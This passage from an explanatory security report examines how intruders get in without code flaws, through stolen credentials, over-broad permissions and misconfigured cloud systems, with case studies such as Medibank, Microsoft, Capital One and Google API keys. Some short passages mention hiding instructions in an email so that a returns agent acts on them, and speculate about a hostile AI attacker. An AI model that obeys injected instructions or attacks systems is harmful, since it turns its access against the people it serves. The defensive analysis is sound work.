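| Intrusions left out of 100 | Only recorded exploits vanish | All doubtful cases vanish too |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, all | 69 | 35 |
| Mandiant, all | 68 | 32 |
| Mandiant, cloud cases | 94 | 68 |

The true figure is presumably between the two columns. The right-hand column gives a very generous estimate, since Mandiant's "other" category includes password guessing and tricking people into running harmful commands. Even so, removing code flaws would cut today's intrusions by between a third and two thirds, which would be an enormous achievement by the standards of computer security. Intruders would still get in, especially to cloud accounts.

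### Would intruders switch routes?

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that nothing else changes. A criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital won't necessarily give up just because its software has no exploitable flaws. If all the intruders who now use exploits found another way in, there would be no reduction in intrusions. If half of them did, 84 or 85 of every 100 intrusions would remain overall, and 97 of every 100 in the cloud.

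Attackers change methods when defenders catch up. Cobalt Strike's Beacon, a program for controlling a computer remotely, turned up in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Verizon connects the move away from Cobalt Strike with defenders' getting better at spotting it, and reports that attackers' use of ordinary help-desk software for remote support grew by 240% in a year. Intruders use these tools after they get in, but there is no obvious reason why they would be less flexible about how they get in. In Mandiant's investigations, phishing emails fell from 22% of intruders' first steps in 2022 to 6% in 2025, and phone calls are now the second most common first step.

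Intruders can also buy access cheaply. Some criminals specialize in gaining footholds and selling them, and Verizon found typical prices of about $700 for access through an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's, which was less than it had expected. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, where attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment, a foothold from an earlier intruder was the most common first step in 2025, at 30%, twice its share in 2024.

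If intruders had fewer exploits, they would probably not switch completely to other routes, for two reasons. First, a gang with one good flaw in Oracle's software can steal from every company that runs it, whereas someone has to make each phone call. Many victims of such campaigns were probably never worth an individual effort. Second, intruders use exploits to steal some of the passwords that open other routes. Intruders took credentials in 28% of the breaches Verizon studied, and some of these will have been used to start later intrusions elsewhere. With fewer exploits, there would be fewer stolen passwords for sale, and prices would presumably rise.

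So far, defenders have been slower to close the other routes than to apply patches. In Verizon's data, companies' suppliers took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts. They corrected half of the cases of missing multi-factor authentication in about a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs.

Rob Joyce may be the best source on how skilled and patient intruders get in. In 2016 he ran Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency. In a talk that January at the Enigma security conference, he said that government hackers do not use zero-days all that often, although people imagine they rely on them. He said that persistence and focus will get an intruder into a large network without a zero-day, and that other routes are easier, less risky and more productive. He described a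 team that takes the time to know a network better than the people who built it and defend it.

Joyce's unit surely had zero-days available, so it used the other routes by choice. The agency had a reason to play down zero-days, since critics were accusing it of hoarding flaws that it should have reported to software makers. But Verizon's recent data fit Joyce's account reasonably well, as about a quarter of the incidents with an espionage motive involved deceiving people.

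The talk is also ten years old. At the time, zero-days took experts a long time to find, and an intruder who used one risked revealing it. If an AI can find a new one overnight, it has less reason to save them, so a hostile AI might well use more exploits than Joyce's team did. This makes removing code flaws more valuable, though removing them does not close the routes that Joyce's team preferred.

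### How far can the figures be trusted?

Investigators often can't tell how an intrusion began. Mandiant leaves such cases out of its percentages. Verizon bases its percentages on about 20,000 breaches, which is close to its total excluding mistakes and misuse, so they seem to include many breaches with unknown origins. If the entire unexplained third had unknown origins, exploits would account for 47% of the known origins instead of 31%. The thought experiment would then leave 53 breaches out of 100.

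Stolen credentials may be more common among the unknown cases than among the known ones. An intruder who logs in with a correct password looks much like an employee, while an exploit is more likely to leave strange files or error messages behind. Late detection adds to the problem, since the typical spy in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 122 days, by which point the records of the first day may be gone. The known cases, on the other hand, overcount stolen credentials to some extent, because Mandiant usually files a case under that heading when the earliest sign of trouble is a valid login. How the intruder got the password may be unknown, and a code flaw could have played a part.

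Both collections also overrepresent some kinds of victims. Mandiant's clients are organizations that call in a specialist, most often technology and financial companies. A small shop that loses control of its email account is unlikely to hire one. Verizon covers a wider range of victims but acknowledges that its data have leaned toward North America and may overrepresent ransomware. Data on industrial equipment are especially sparse. Verizon considers its almost 800 incidents from mining companies and utilities too few for a detailed analysis, which makes it harder to test Buterin's claim about the systems that keep people alive.

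In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue points out that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded and someone noticed and reported it. The percentages are therefore shares of successful attacks against the defenses that organizations had in 2025. They don't measure how likely each route is to work. A route with a 6% share might be difficult, or it might be easy but still take more effort than most criminals need to make.

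That distinction matters when the intruder is an AI. Most of the people behind these breaches want money, and they choose routes that suit their skills and working hours. An AI that could make ten thousand convincing phone calls at once, or find zero-days at will, would have different constraints. Verizon gives some indication of what people ask AI for, based on 793 users whom Anthropic sanctioned for malicious use of its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques for getting in that they sought help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. These were human attackers using an AI assistant, and Anthropic rated less than 1% of them as high or critical risks. Phishing's share of first steps in actual breaches has hardly changed in Verizon's data, so the AI's help may not have made much difference yet.

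The data are also already dated, because both collections stop before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The next editions could show exploits accounting for a larger share of intrusions if attackers have used AI bug-finding better than defenders, or a smaller share if patching has kept up.

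## How do stolen credentials and excessive permissions let intruders in?

A flawless login program still lets in a thief who enters an employee's correct password, so the break-ins that Verizon and Mandiant trace to stolen credentials could happen even if no code had flaws.

After a user logs in, the system also checks whether the account has permission each time the user tries to open a file or change a setting. Administrators set these permissions, and the system applies them even where they are too generous. What an intruder can do with a stolen credential therefore depends largely on the account's permissions. At the furniture retailer, an account that can only look up stock levels is of little use to an intruder, but one that can reset other people's passwords may let the intruder into all of their accounts.

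### How credentials leak

Many passwords leak from people's own computers. Browsers offer to save passwords, and malicious programs known as infostealers copy the saved passwords and send them to criminals. If this happens on an employee's home computer, the employer's security team may never find out. The home computer may hold work passwords even if the employee never typed them there, since browsers can sync saved passwords across a person's devices.

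Reusing passwords puts people at risk even if their computers are free of malware. A thief who has stolen ten million pairs of email addresses and passwords from a hobby forum can use a program to try each pair on other sites. If only one pair in a thousand also works at a particular online shop, the thief gets into 10,000 accounts there.

Logging in also creates a new credential, called a session token. After checking the password and any second proof, the site gives the browser this long random string, which the browser sends with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each page. Anyone who copies the token can take over the session without giving the second proof, because the real user has already given it. Infostealers can often take these tokens along with the passwords, which is one reason multi-factor authentication helps less once malware is on the machine.

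Programs also need credentials, for instance to reach a database, and developers often write them directly into the code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding these "secrets", scans changes to public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Deleting the line that contains a secret doesn't make it private again, because the repository keeps the earlier versions.

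Most of these secrets probably don't work. In two smaller collections that GitGuardian tested, it could confirm only about a tenth as working. But a tenth of 28.65 million would be nearly three million working secrets in a single year, and the true share could be higher because GitGuardian can't test many types of secret.

Companies are even less careful with internal code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32% of internal repositories, compared with under 6% of public ones, presumably because developers assume that no outsider will read the internal ones. In October 2025 a criminal group copied 28,000 internal repositories from the consulting arm of the software company Red Hat. The repositories held reports on work for about 800 client organizations, including passwords, access tokens and details of the clients' networks. The group claimed to have used some of these credentials to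 get into the clients' systems.

Employees also paste passwords into chats and support tickets, often because something has broken and a colleague needs access quickly. Of the leaks that GitGuardian found inside companies in 2025, 28% were only in such tools, and it rated more than half of those as critical. The other 72% appeared in code, so a scanner that looks for secrets can find most of the leaks in this sample. But the sample doesn't include passwords that infostealers took from browsers or that people reused.

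The Shai-Hulud 2 attack of late 2025 gives an idea of how many secrets a developer's machine holds. Attackers hid malicious code in packages on npm, a public collection of ready-made program parts, and the code searched every machine that installed one of them. GitGuardian later examined what the attackers had collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret was stored in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would usually have left others behind. GitGuardian also found that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 405 held more than a hundred. Over half of the machines were servers that whole teams share to build and test software automatically.

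### How long they keep working

Replacing a leaked password makes it harmless, but owners often don't do this. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it first found them on public GitHub. Of those from 2022, 64% still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025.

Owners who don't replace a secret in the first year seem to leave it in place for a long time. When GitGuardian tested the 2022 group a year earlier, nearly 70% still worked, and only about one in twelve of those stopped working during 2025. At that pace, half of the secrets that work today would still work in about 2033. By comparison, organizations typically finish patching an exploited flaw in 43 days.

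Replacing a key is often hard. Over the years, people may have copied the retailer's database key into the web shop, the nightly sales report and a supplier's script. Whoever cancels the old key has to find every copy first, or the programs still using it will stop working, possibly in the middle of a sale. Leaving the old key active avoids that immediate disruption.

The 64% doesn't measure how many keys are dangerous. GitGuardian says a working secret can be nearly worthless, for example if it opens only a test system. Owners also presumably replace the important ones fastest. Still, anyone who finds a working key on GitHub can use it, and no software maker can release a fix that cancels it everywhere.

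### Permissions as a graph

Administrators usually grant permissions one at a time and for good reasons, but much of the danger comes from how the permissions connect. A directed graph can show these connections. It has a dot for every account, group and service account in a company, and an arrow from one dot to another wherever the first has a permission that lets it take control of the second, for example by resetting its password. An intruder who controls one dot can get to every dot that the arrows lead to, however many steps away.

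Three permissions at the furniture retailer show how this works.

| Account | Permission | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, a shift leader | May reset the passwords of warehouse staff | Temporary workers forget theirs at weekends, when the help desk is closed |
| Omar, the warehouse manager | May issue new keys for the stock program's service account | The keys expire every 90 days and somebody has to renew them |
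| The stock program's service account | May add accounts to groups | It puts each new supplier's account into the right group |

An intruder who has Dana's password can reset Omar's and log in as Omar. If Omar's login requires a second proof of identity, the intruder must get around that too. As Omar, the intruder issues a new key for the stock program and uses it to sign in as the service account. The service account has permission to add accounts to groups, including the administrators group. The intruder adds Dana's account to that group and now controls the retailer's whole network.

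Nobody decided that Dana should have this power, and every program involved applied its rules correctly. An administrator who reviewed Dana's permissions would see only the right to help warehouse workers with their passwords. The path is easy to break once someone notices it. The stock program needs to add accounts only to the supplier groups, so an administrator can restrict it to those groups without disrupting anyone's work.

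Paths from one account to another are hard to notice because their number can grow very quickly. If every account could take over three others, with no overlap, an intruder with one account could reach 3 others in one step, 39 within three steps and 363 within five. Real companies have a lot of overlap, so these numbers are too high for most of them, but a person checking permissions one by one would still miss most of the longer paths. Defenders and intruders can both use programs that graph these paths automatically. The Stack describes one of them, BloodHound, as mapping attack paths and permissions in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts.

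### A saved password at Medibank

In 2022 intruders stole personal information about roughly 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer. The most detailed public account is the *Concise Statement* (2024) that the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, filed in its court case against Medibank. Its contents are allegations, and Medibank said it would defend the case (iTnews, *Medibank taken to court by Australia’s privacy watchdog*). A class action over the breach is set for trial in October 2027 (Maguire, 2026, *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*).

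According to the regulator, a man who worked on Medibank's IT service desk for an outside contractor saved his Medibank passwords in his personal browser profile on his work computer. When he later signed in to the same profile at home, the browser copied the passwords to his own computer, and an infostealer took them from there around August 7.

One of the passwords belonged to an administrator account that could reach most of Medibank's systems, if not all of them. An intruder tested it on the company's email server on August 12. On about August 23, the intruder used it to log in to Medibank's VPN, the service through which staff connect to the internal network from outside. The VPN accepted either a certificate stored on an approved device or a username and password. If it had required both, the stolen password alone would not have been enough.

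Medibank's security software emailed alerts to a team on August 24 and 25. According to the regulator, neither Medibank nor its service provider dealt with them properly. Over the next seven weeks, the intruder copied about 520 gigabytes of data, including diagnoses and passport numbers. The intruder also got into an internal documentation site that described how one of the customer databases was organized.

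A code flaw came up only late in the Medibank breach. On October 11 the company's security team acted on an alert about changes to files needed to exploit a known flaw in Microsoft's email server, and Medibank called in investigators. Five days later one of them noticed that suspicious amounts of data had left the network. By then the intruder had been getting in for almost two months using only a password.

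The intruder also didn't need to search for a path through the permission graph, because the first account could already reach nearly everything. The regulator argues that Medibank should have required a second proof of identity at the VPN and limited each account to what its user's job needed. The second proof would probably have kept this intruder out. Narrower permissions would still have let the intruder in, but they could have made the login far less useful.

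### A forgotten test account at Microsoft

The 2023–24 intrusion at Microsoft did depend on a path. Microsoft (2024) attributes it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's cloud keeps each organization's accounts in a separate area called a tenant. The company had an old test tenant in addition to its main corporate one.

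The intruders got into the test tenant by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. To avoid triggering a block, they limited the number of accounts they targeted and made few attempts on each. They sent the attempts through home internet connections. One old test account had a guessable password and no multi-factor authentication.

From this account the intruders took over an old test application. Applications in Microsoft's cloud can have their own permissions, and this one had extensive rights in the corporate tenant. *Microsoft Breach* (Robbins, 2024) explains that an application can have its main record in one tenant and a working account in another. Anyone who can add a key to the main record can use that key to sign in to the second tenant as the application. Robbins, a co-creator of BloodHound, believes the intruders did this.

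Once inside the corporate tenant, they created a new user account and several applications, and used that account to approve the applications. They then used the old test application to give the new ones permission to open employees' mailboxes. Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024. Microsoft's description of the attack mentions no code flaw.

Microsoft doesn't say which permission the old application had. Robbins thinks it was most likely one that lets an application grant permissions to any application, including itself. Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* infers a different one, which lets an application appoint administrators. The difference matters little in practice because Robbins considers both equivalent to full control of the tenant. If that is right, the intruders could have done much more than read email.

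Astrix Security suggests one way a test application could come to have so much power. A programmer might build an application in the test tenant, get an administrator to approve it in the real one to see whether it works, and then forget to delete the test version. This is a guess, but busy people do make this sort of mistake.

Such permissions were also hard to notice. Robbins warns that their names can mislead, since one that seems to allow changes to the entire directory is much weaker than it sounds. When Robbins wrote, Microsoft's administration page showed which applications had these permissions but didn't name them. To identify the permissions, an administrator had to open the browser's developer tools and look up long identification codes. Robbins recommends looking first for powerful applications whose main record belongs to another tenant, and says that free tools can find paths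 like this one, though not easily.

Microsoft says its current rules would require anyone setting up the same test tenant today to use multi-factor authentication. This helps protect new accounts, but the intruders got in through an old one. Microsoft makes the software in question and has many security specialists, so a lack of expertise was probably not the problem.

### A guessed address at Anthropic

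A handful of outsiders started using Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the same day Project Glasswing gave selected partners access to it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that looks for information about unreleased AI models.

One of them had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that work. The group did not know the new model's online address. According to Slashdot's extract of Bloomberg's report, it guessed the address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Details of that format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several AI developers.

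Hiding a model's web address is a poor substitute for checking permissions. If the contractor's account had been limited to the models it was meant to evaluate, the system should have refused access even to someone who guessed the address correctly. The group's source told Bloomberg that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that the account's permissions were much too broad, though Anthropic has not published the details.

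Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives too much weight to an earlier breach at Mercor, which attackers had broken into through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. The article concludes that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor". The Mercor breach helped the group guess an address, but they needed the contractor's login to make use of it.

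The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the members had avoided cybersecurity tasks and mostly built simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that its core systems were affected.

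*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an estimate by David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Lindner also thinks that if a random online forum could get hold of the model, China must already have it. That is speculation, but the forum's method required no rare skill. Anthropic had arguably the world's best AI for finding code flaws, but it would not have helped unless someone had also used it to check who could reach the model.

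Anthropic's connections to other companies caused it trouble again in October, when AI agents run by the startup Cathedral got in through flaws in business software Anthropic used, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

### AI agents need accounts too

An AI agent that only answers questions needs few permissions, but one that handles returns for the furniture retailer has to read customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds. It will need a credential for each of these systems. If 40 employees each get an assistant with access to five systems, the retailer may have 200 new credentials to track.

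These credentials are often weaker than a person's. When an agent works overnight, nobody is there to confirm its login on a phone, so it usually signs in with only a key or token, and a thief who copies that can sign in too. Well-run companies close people's accounts when they leave, but nobody may remember to close the account of an agent set up for a trial. That account can then stay open, like Microsoft's old test application.

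Agents' keys are already leaking. GitGuardian found 1.28 million secrets for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Many developers connect agents to other software through MCP, a standard released in late 2024, and list the connections in a settings file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. The keys end up there partly because the official instructions for popular MCP tools often tell users to put them directly in the file.

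Even a few leaked keys can have serious consequences. In January 2026, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw became extremely popular within days. GitGuardian soon found more than 180 secrets in its users' public files. One gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another gave full control of the servers that ran a financial startup's programs.

Over 2025, code changes that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code exposed secrets about twice as often as the average change on GitHub. The rate peaked in August and had fallen to the human level by December, perhaps because the models got better. Careless AI-written code may therefore be a temporary problem, but agents will still need credentials even if they write code well.

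Their permissions are the bigger worry. An agent is useful because it can act in several systems at once, but this also adds many arrows to the permission graph. Suppose the retailer's returns agent can read the shared mailbox and change customer accounts. Anyone who can give the agent instructions may then be able to change customer accounts through it, even if they don't have permission to do so themselves. Even an outsider may be able to do this by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads.

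Companies that host tools for many agents concentrate the risk further. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a service that runs MCP tools for thousands of customers. The flaw let them read a private file that contained a token. Because the token had far more permissions than it needed, it gave control over more than 3,000 hosted tools and access to customers' keys. A code scanner might have caught the flaw, but a token with fewer permissions would have limited the damage from any flaw that exposed the file.

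Defensive AIs also have accounts, and their credentials can be stolen. A near-peer AI that checks a company's permissions must be able to read them all, and one that repairs them must be able to change them. An intruder who stole such an AI's credentials would not need to look for a path to an administrator's account.

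## How do misconfigured systems and cloud accounts let intruders in?

An intruder doesn't need to steal a password if a system requires none or still accepts the default one printed in its manual. These misconfigurations leave a system open even when its code has no flaws. Software makers write one program for many customers, and a setting that is safe for one may be dangerous for another. A program without a login is harmless on a laptop nobody else can reach, but on a public server it lets everyone in. The source code shows that the program allows both uses, but not which one a given owner chose.

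### Settings that leave a system open

Most network equipment has a management page, where an administrator logs in to change how the equipment works. The page's code may check passwords perfectly, but it is still a mistake to make the page reachable from the whole internet, because anyone can then try passwords on it. If the management page of the furniture retailer's router is reachable only from inside the head office, a thief elsewhere can't use it even with the right password.

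Default passwords are a related problem. Manufacturers ship equipment with a default password so that an installer can log in the first time. The code correctly compares what the user types with the stored password, even if that password is still the default. Scanning the code may reveal that a default exists, but not which customers never changed it.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes the sabotage of at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on December 29, 2025. Both kinds of mistake played a part. Each farm had a FortiGate device, which combined a firewall with a VPN login for remote staff. (An AI-assisted campaign also targeted FortiGate devices in 2026.) At every farm, the VPN login could be reached from the internet and didn't require a second proof of identity.

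Behind these devices, the intruders found control equipment that still had its default passwords. They used an account named "Default" to load damaged software onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and they deleted all the files on others. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely.

At some sites, the computers that display the equipment's status had an administrator password other than the default. The intruders tried and failed to break it, and those computers were not damaged.

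Some of the controllers could have checked that new software came from the maker, but nobody had turned this feature on. Even if someone had, a code flaw would have let the intruders bypass it. The intruders may also have used a code flaw to get their foothold, because some of the FortiGate devices had been vulnerable in the past. CERT Polska can't tell whether they did, because they erased the devices' records. They may instead have used a single stolen password, since companies in this industry often use the same one at several sites. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* confirms that the VPN logins were open in this way at more than 30 sites.

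On the same day, during a spell of snowstorms, the intruders attacked a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. They got in through VPN accounts that also lacked two-factor authentication. Security software blocked their destructive program before it could do any damage. The plant's access rules were no stricter than those at many ordinary companies, although Buterin expects people to protect systems that keep them alive better than ordinary ones.

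Some services have no login, such as Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. A standard installation doesn't need one because it answers only requests from the same machine. But *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the official package for Docker, a popular way of installing server programs, accepts requests from any network when users follow the standard instructions. Tutorials also tell people to change the standard installation to do the same. Unless a firewall blocks them, strangers can then use the computer's processing power and delete its models.

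Medical imaging systems can lack a login because DICOM, the standard hospitals use to exchange X-rays and other scans, makes checking who is connecting optional. Many products come with the check switched off, and these can accept connections from anyone while fully complying with the standard.

Cloud storage needs a public setting because companies use it to publish files. A retailer, for example, wants its folder of product photos to be public and its folder of order records to be private. The storage program handles both folders the same way, and nothing in its code marks the order records as private.

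Debug pages help programmers diagnose problems in a program. Some let them download a heap dump, a copy of the program's working memory, which can contain passwords and private messages, so leaving such a page on a public machine is dangerous. NVD's *CVE-2025-48927 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the message-archiving service TeleMessage had such a page exposed until early May 2025, and that attackers used it that month. The problem was a setting, yet it has a CVE number, so the CVE catalogue is not limited to flaws in code as strictly as its definition suggests.

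The last common mistake is an over-broad cloud role. A role is a set of permissions that a server or program can use, and each unnecessary permission may add a path to the permission graph. A program with too many permissions runs normally, so no error message prompts anyone to fix the role, as one would if the program had too few and stopped working.

### What scans of the internet find

Researchers can count some of these mistakes by sending a harmless request to every ordinary internet address and recording which systems respond. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) did this for DICOM in January 2026 and found 3,979 servers that accepted connections from strangers, without encryption or a login. For ethical reasons, the team didn't request patient records, so they don't know how many servers would have released them. But most DICOM products make no further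 checks after accepting a connection.

Of these servers, 1,551 also had known code flaws that an outsider could exploit. Installing every available patch would remove those flaws, but all 3,979 servers would presumably still accept strangers. About half showed no sign of maintenance over the next five months. The researchers warned the people responsible, but this led to only a modest, short-lived improvement.

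Counts like this can easily be too high because some of the apparent servers are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to watch attackers. Yaben and colleagues cut their total by 39% when they filtered out honeypots and other false signals.

Xu and colleagues scanned for open Ollama servers every day for a year. The daily count rose from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 a year later. Over the whole year they found open servers at 152,137 addresses, but that total overstates how many were open at any one time, because a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day and a single server may have used several. Some of the servers may also have been decoys.

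The researchers tracked addresses running versions of Ollama with any of five known flaws. For each flaw, fewer than 3% of the affected addresses had upgraded by the end of the study. Newer versions spread mainly because old servers disappeared and people set up new ones.

Similar problems affect MCP servers, which connect AI agents to other software. In its largest measurement run, in July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 internet-facing MCP servers, of which 106 let anyone use their tools without a credential. The servers were found through public registries and search services, so they may not represent MCP servers in general.

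These scans show that anyone with a scanning program can find thousands of open systems. They can't measure what share of all systems is misconfigured, because properly closed systems don't respond. They also miss roles with overly broad permissions, which aren't visible from outside.

*A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) studied the unsolicited traffic that arrives at cloud addresses. Scanners that probed only the cloud concentrated on web and business services, which suggests that their operators were looking for misconfigured applications and exposed management pages. About 45% of the scanners that reached these addresses were running on Linode, Akamai's cloud service.

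### What is different about the cloud

In a cloud account, adding a server, copying a disk and destroying a backup are all requests to the same control interface, whereas in a traditional office they may require getting into three different rooms. Administrators can use a website, typed commands or template files, but every change eventually goes through this interface, as Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. Someone who steals a powerful enough credential can therefore rebuild or delete a company's systems remotely.

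Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that extortionists have deleted backups from cloud storage and, in some cases, taken over a company's cloud tenant and locked the defenders out of their own emergency accounts. Managing systems through a cloud account also helps defenders, because the provider can record every change in one log, but someone still has to read that log.

The provider and the customer divide responsibility for security. Broadly, the provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software it runs itself, while the customer decides who gets an account and what may face the internet. According to Banking Dive, Amazon's cloud security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said that only customers know "what they intended with resources under their control". A provider can see that one of the retailer's folders is public, but it can't tell that the retailer meant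 to publish a different one.

But providers choose the default settings and can warn their customers. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the daily sightings of open Ollama servers, so those ten could reach the customers behind nearly half of the sightings.

Cloud settings also drift from the template files that a company has reviewed. Yang and colleagues interviewed people at a major cloud provider and found that engineers bypass the templates in emergencies, because changing a live setting is faster than editing a file and deploying it. Engineers also do it while experimenting with performance, or when they need extra logging to track down a fault. Often nobody copies the change back into the files.

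Drift can also occur without anyone changing the settings. *RIVA* (2026) describes how the provider's interface may create a server or folder with a missing or wrong setting and report no error.

Terraform, the most widely used template program, can detect changes to servers it created, but it doesn't detect servers created by other means. The retailer's files could therefore pass every review while a forgotten test server that appears in none of them is open to the internet. And if an engineer makes a public folder private by hand but leaves the template file unchanged, the next update may make the folder public again.

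Comparing the files with the live account produces many alerts, most of them about harmless changes. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, ranks changes by how dangerous they are, so that an administrator can ignore the minor ones. In a test on more than 150 Amazon cloud projects, this cut the number of alerts by 73% and kept 94% of the changes that mattered for security, though the 6% it missed could include one that an intruder could use.

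### Capital One, step by step

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data that the US bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud. It included the personal information of about 100 million people, mostly from credit card applications. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022, and the court documents describe the intrusion in unusual detail.

According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Thompson* (2025), Thompson wrote a program that scanned millions of addresses belonging to Amazon cloud customers for misconfigured web application firewalls. These firewalls are supposed to filter requests before they reach a server. Capital One's firewall let outside commands through, and the server behind it carried them out.

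The theft took only three commands, according to the *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2019). The first obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role", apparently the firewall's own. A cloud server can request credentials for its role from an internal address that outsiders can't reach, so Thompson made the server send the request, a technique called server-side request forgery. The second command used the role to list more than 700 storage folders, and the third copied data from them to Thompson's computer.

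| Step | What made it possible | Kind of defect |
|---|---|---|
| An outside command reaches the server, which carries it out | Capital One's firewall configuration | Setting |
| The server fetches the role's credentials for Thompson | Amazon's service gave them to the server without further proof | Arguably a code flaw, in the service's design |
| The role lists the folders | Capital One allowed this, although the role didn't normally do it | Permission |
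| The role copies the data | Capital One also allowed the role to read the files | Permission |
| Nobody stops the theft for almost four months | Poor handling of alerts and weak checks on outgoing data | Procedure |

Thompson first copied the data on March 22. Capital One began investigating only after a stranger emailed on July 17 to say that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub.

The US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined Capital One $80 million. Its *Consent Order* (2020) traces the problem to around 2015, when the bank failed to assess the risks properly before moving its systems to the cloud. The bank's internal auditors then missed many weaknesses, and when they did raise concerns, the board didn't always hold managers to account. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

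Amazon and its critics disagreed about the second row of the table. Schmidt wrote in a letter that the forged request "was not the primary factor" and blamed the firewall settings and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren replied that Amazon's competitors had dealt with such requests years earlier and that Amazon shared the blame for selling a defective service, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office.

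Capital One could have protected itself with a better firewall setting or a narrower role. But Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and stole data from at least 30. The victims described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) include a company that sold protection against data theft. A safer design at Amazon could have protected many of these organizations at once.

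The Ninth Circuit notes that Thompson downloaded data only if the stolen credentials permitted it, so narrower roles may have spared some of the 200 victims from data theft. She also used some of the credentials to create new servers in victims' accounts and mine cryptocurrency, leaving the victims to pay the bills.

An AI scanner that read the firewall's code could have found that the program followed its settings correctly. A scanner that read the code of Amazon's credential service might have flagged the design, but the service was working as Amazon intended. SecureWorld reports that Amazon responded by promising to scan the internet for customers' misconfigured firewalls, much as Thompson had done.

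### Google keys that became secrets

At Capital One, somebody had chosen a bad setting. A Google Cloud key problem that became public in February 2026 also affected customers who had followed Google's instructions.

Suppose the furniture retailer put a map of its shops on its website in 2022. The map needs an API key, a string of characters that Google uses to identify which customer to bill. Google told developers to paste the key into the page, where any visitor can read it, and said in its guidance for another product that such keys weren't secrets. Three years later, a colleague switches on Gemini, Google's AI service, in the same Google Cloud project to try writing product descriptions. The old map key now works for Gemini too. Anyone who copies it from the website can read files that the retailer has uploaded to Gemini and use the service at the retailer's expense.

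Nobody changed the web page, and Google sent no warning. The retailer could have avoided the problem by restricting the key to maps, but Google made new keys unrestricted by default.

Joe Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked credentials. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes a search of a large archive of web pages from November 2025. The search found 2,863 working keys that gave access to Gemini. There were probably more, because the archive covers only part of the web. The keys' owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed.

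A code scanner would have been correct to pass that page in February 2023 but wrong to pass the same code three years later. It could have detected the difference only by trying the key or checking the project's settings. When Truffle Security reported the problem on November 21, 2025, Google's staff first replied that the keys were working as intended. They reclassified it as a bug after seeing examples from Google's own websites.

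Some customers lost money when their API keys were stolen. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of the theft.

Google could fix this centrally because it runs the service that accepts the keys. In December 2025 it began blocking exposed keys from Gemini, and on June 19, 2026, Gemini started rejecting all unrestricted keys of the old type. Google planned to stop accepting the remaining old keys by September and replace them with keys that work only for Gemini by default. The June change protected customers who had never heard of the problem, without requiring them to edit their web pages. It came almost seven months after the first report, and for about four of those months anyone could read how to use the keys.

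## How do intruders get in by deceiving people, and does AI make it easier?

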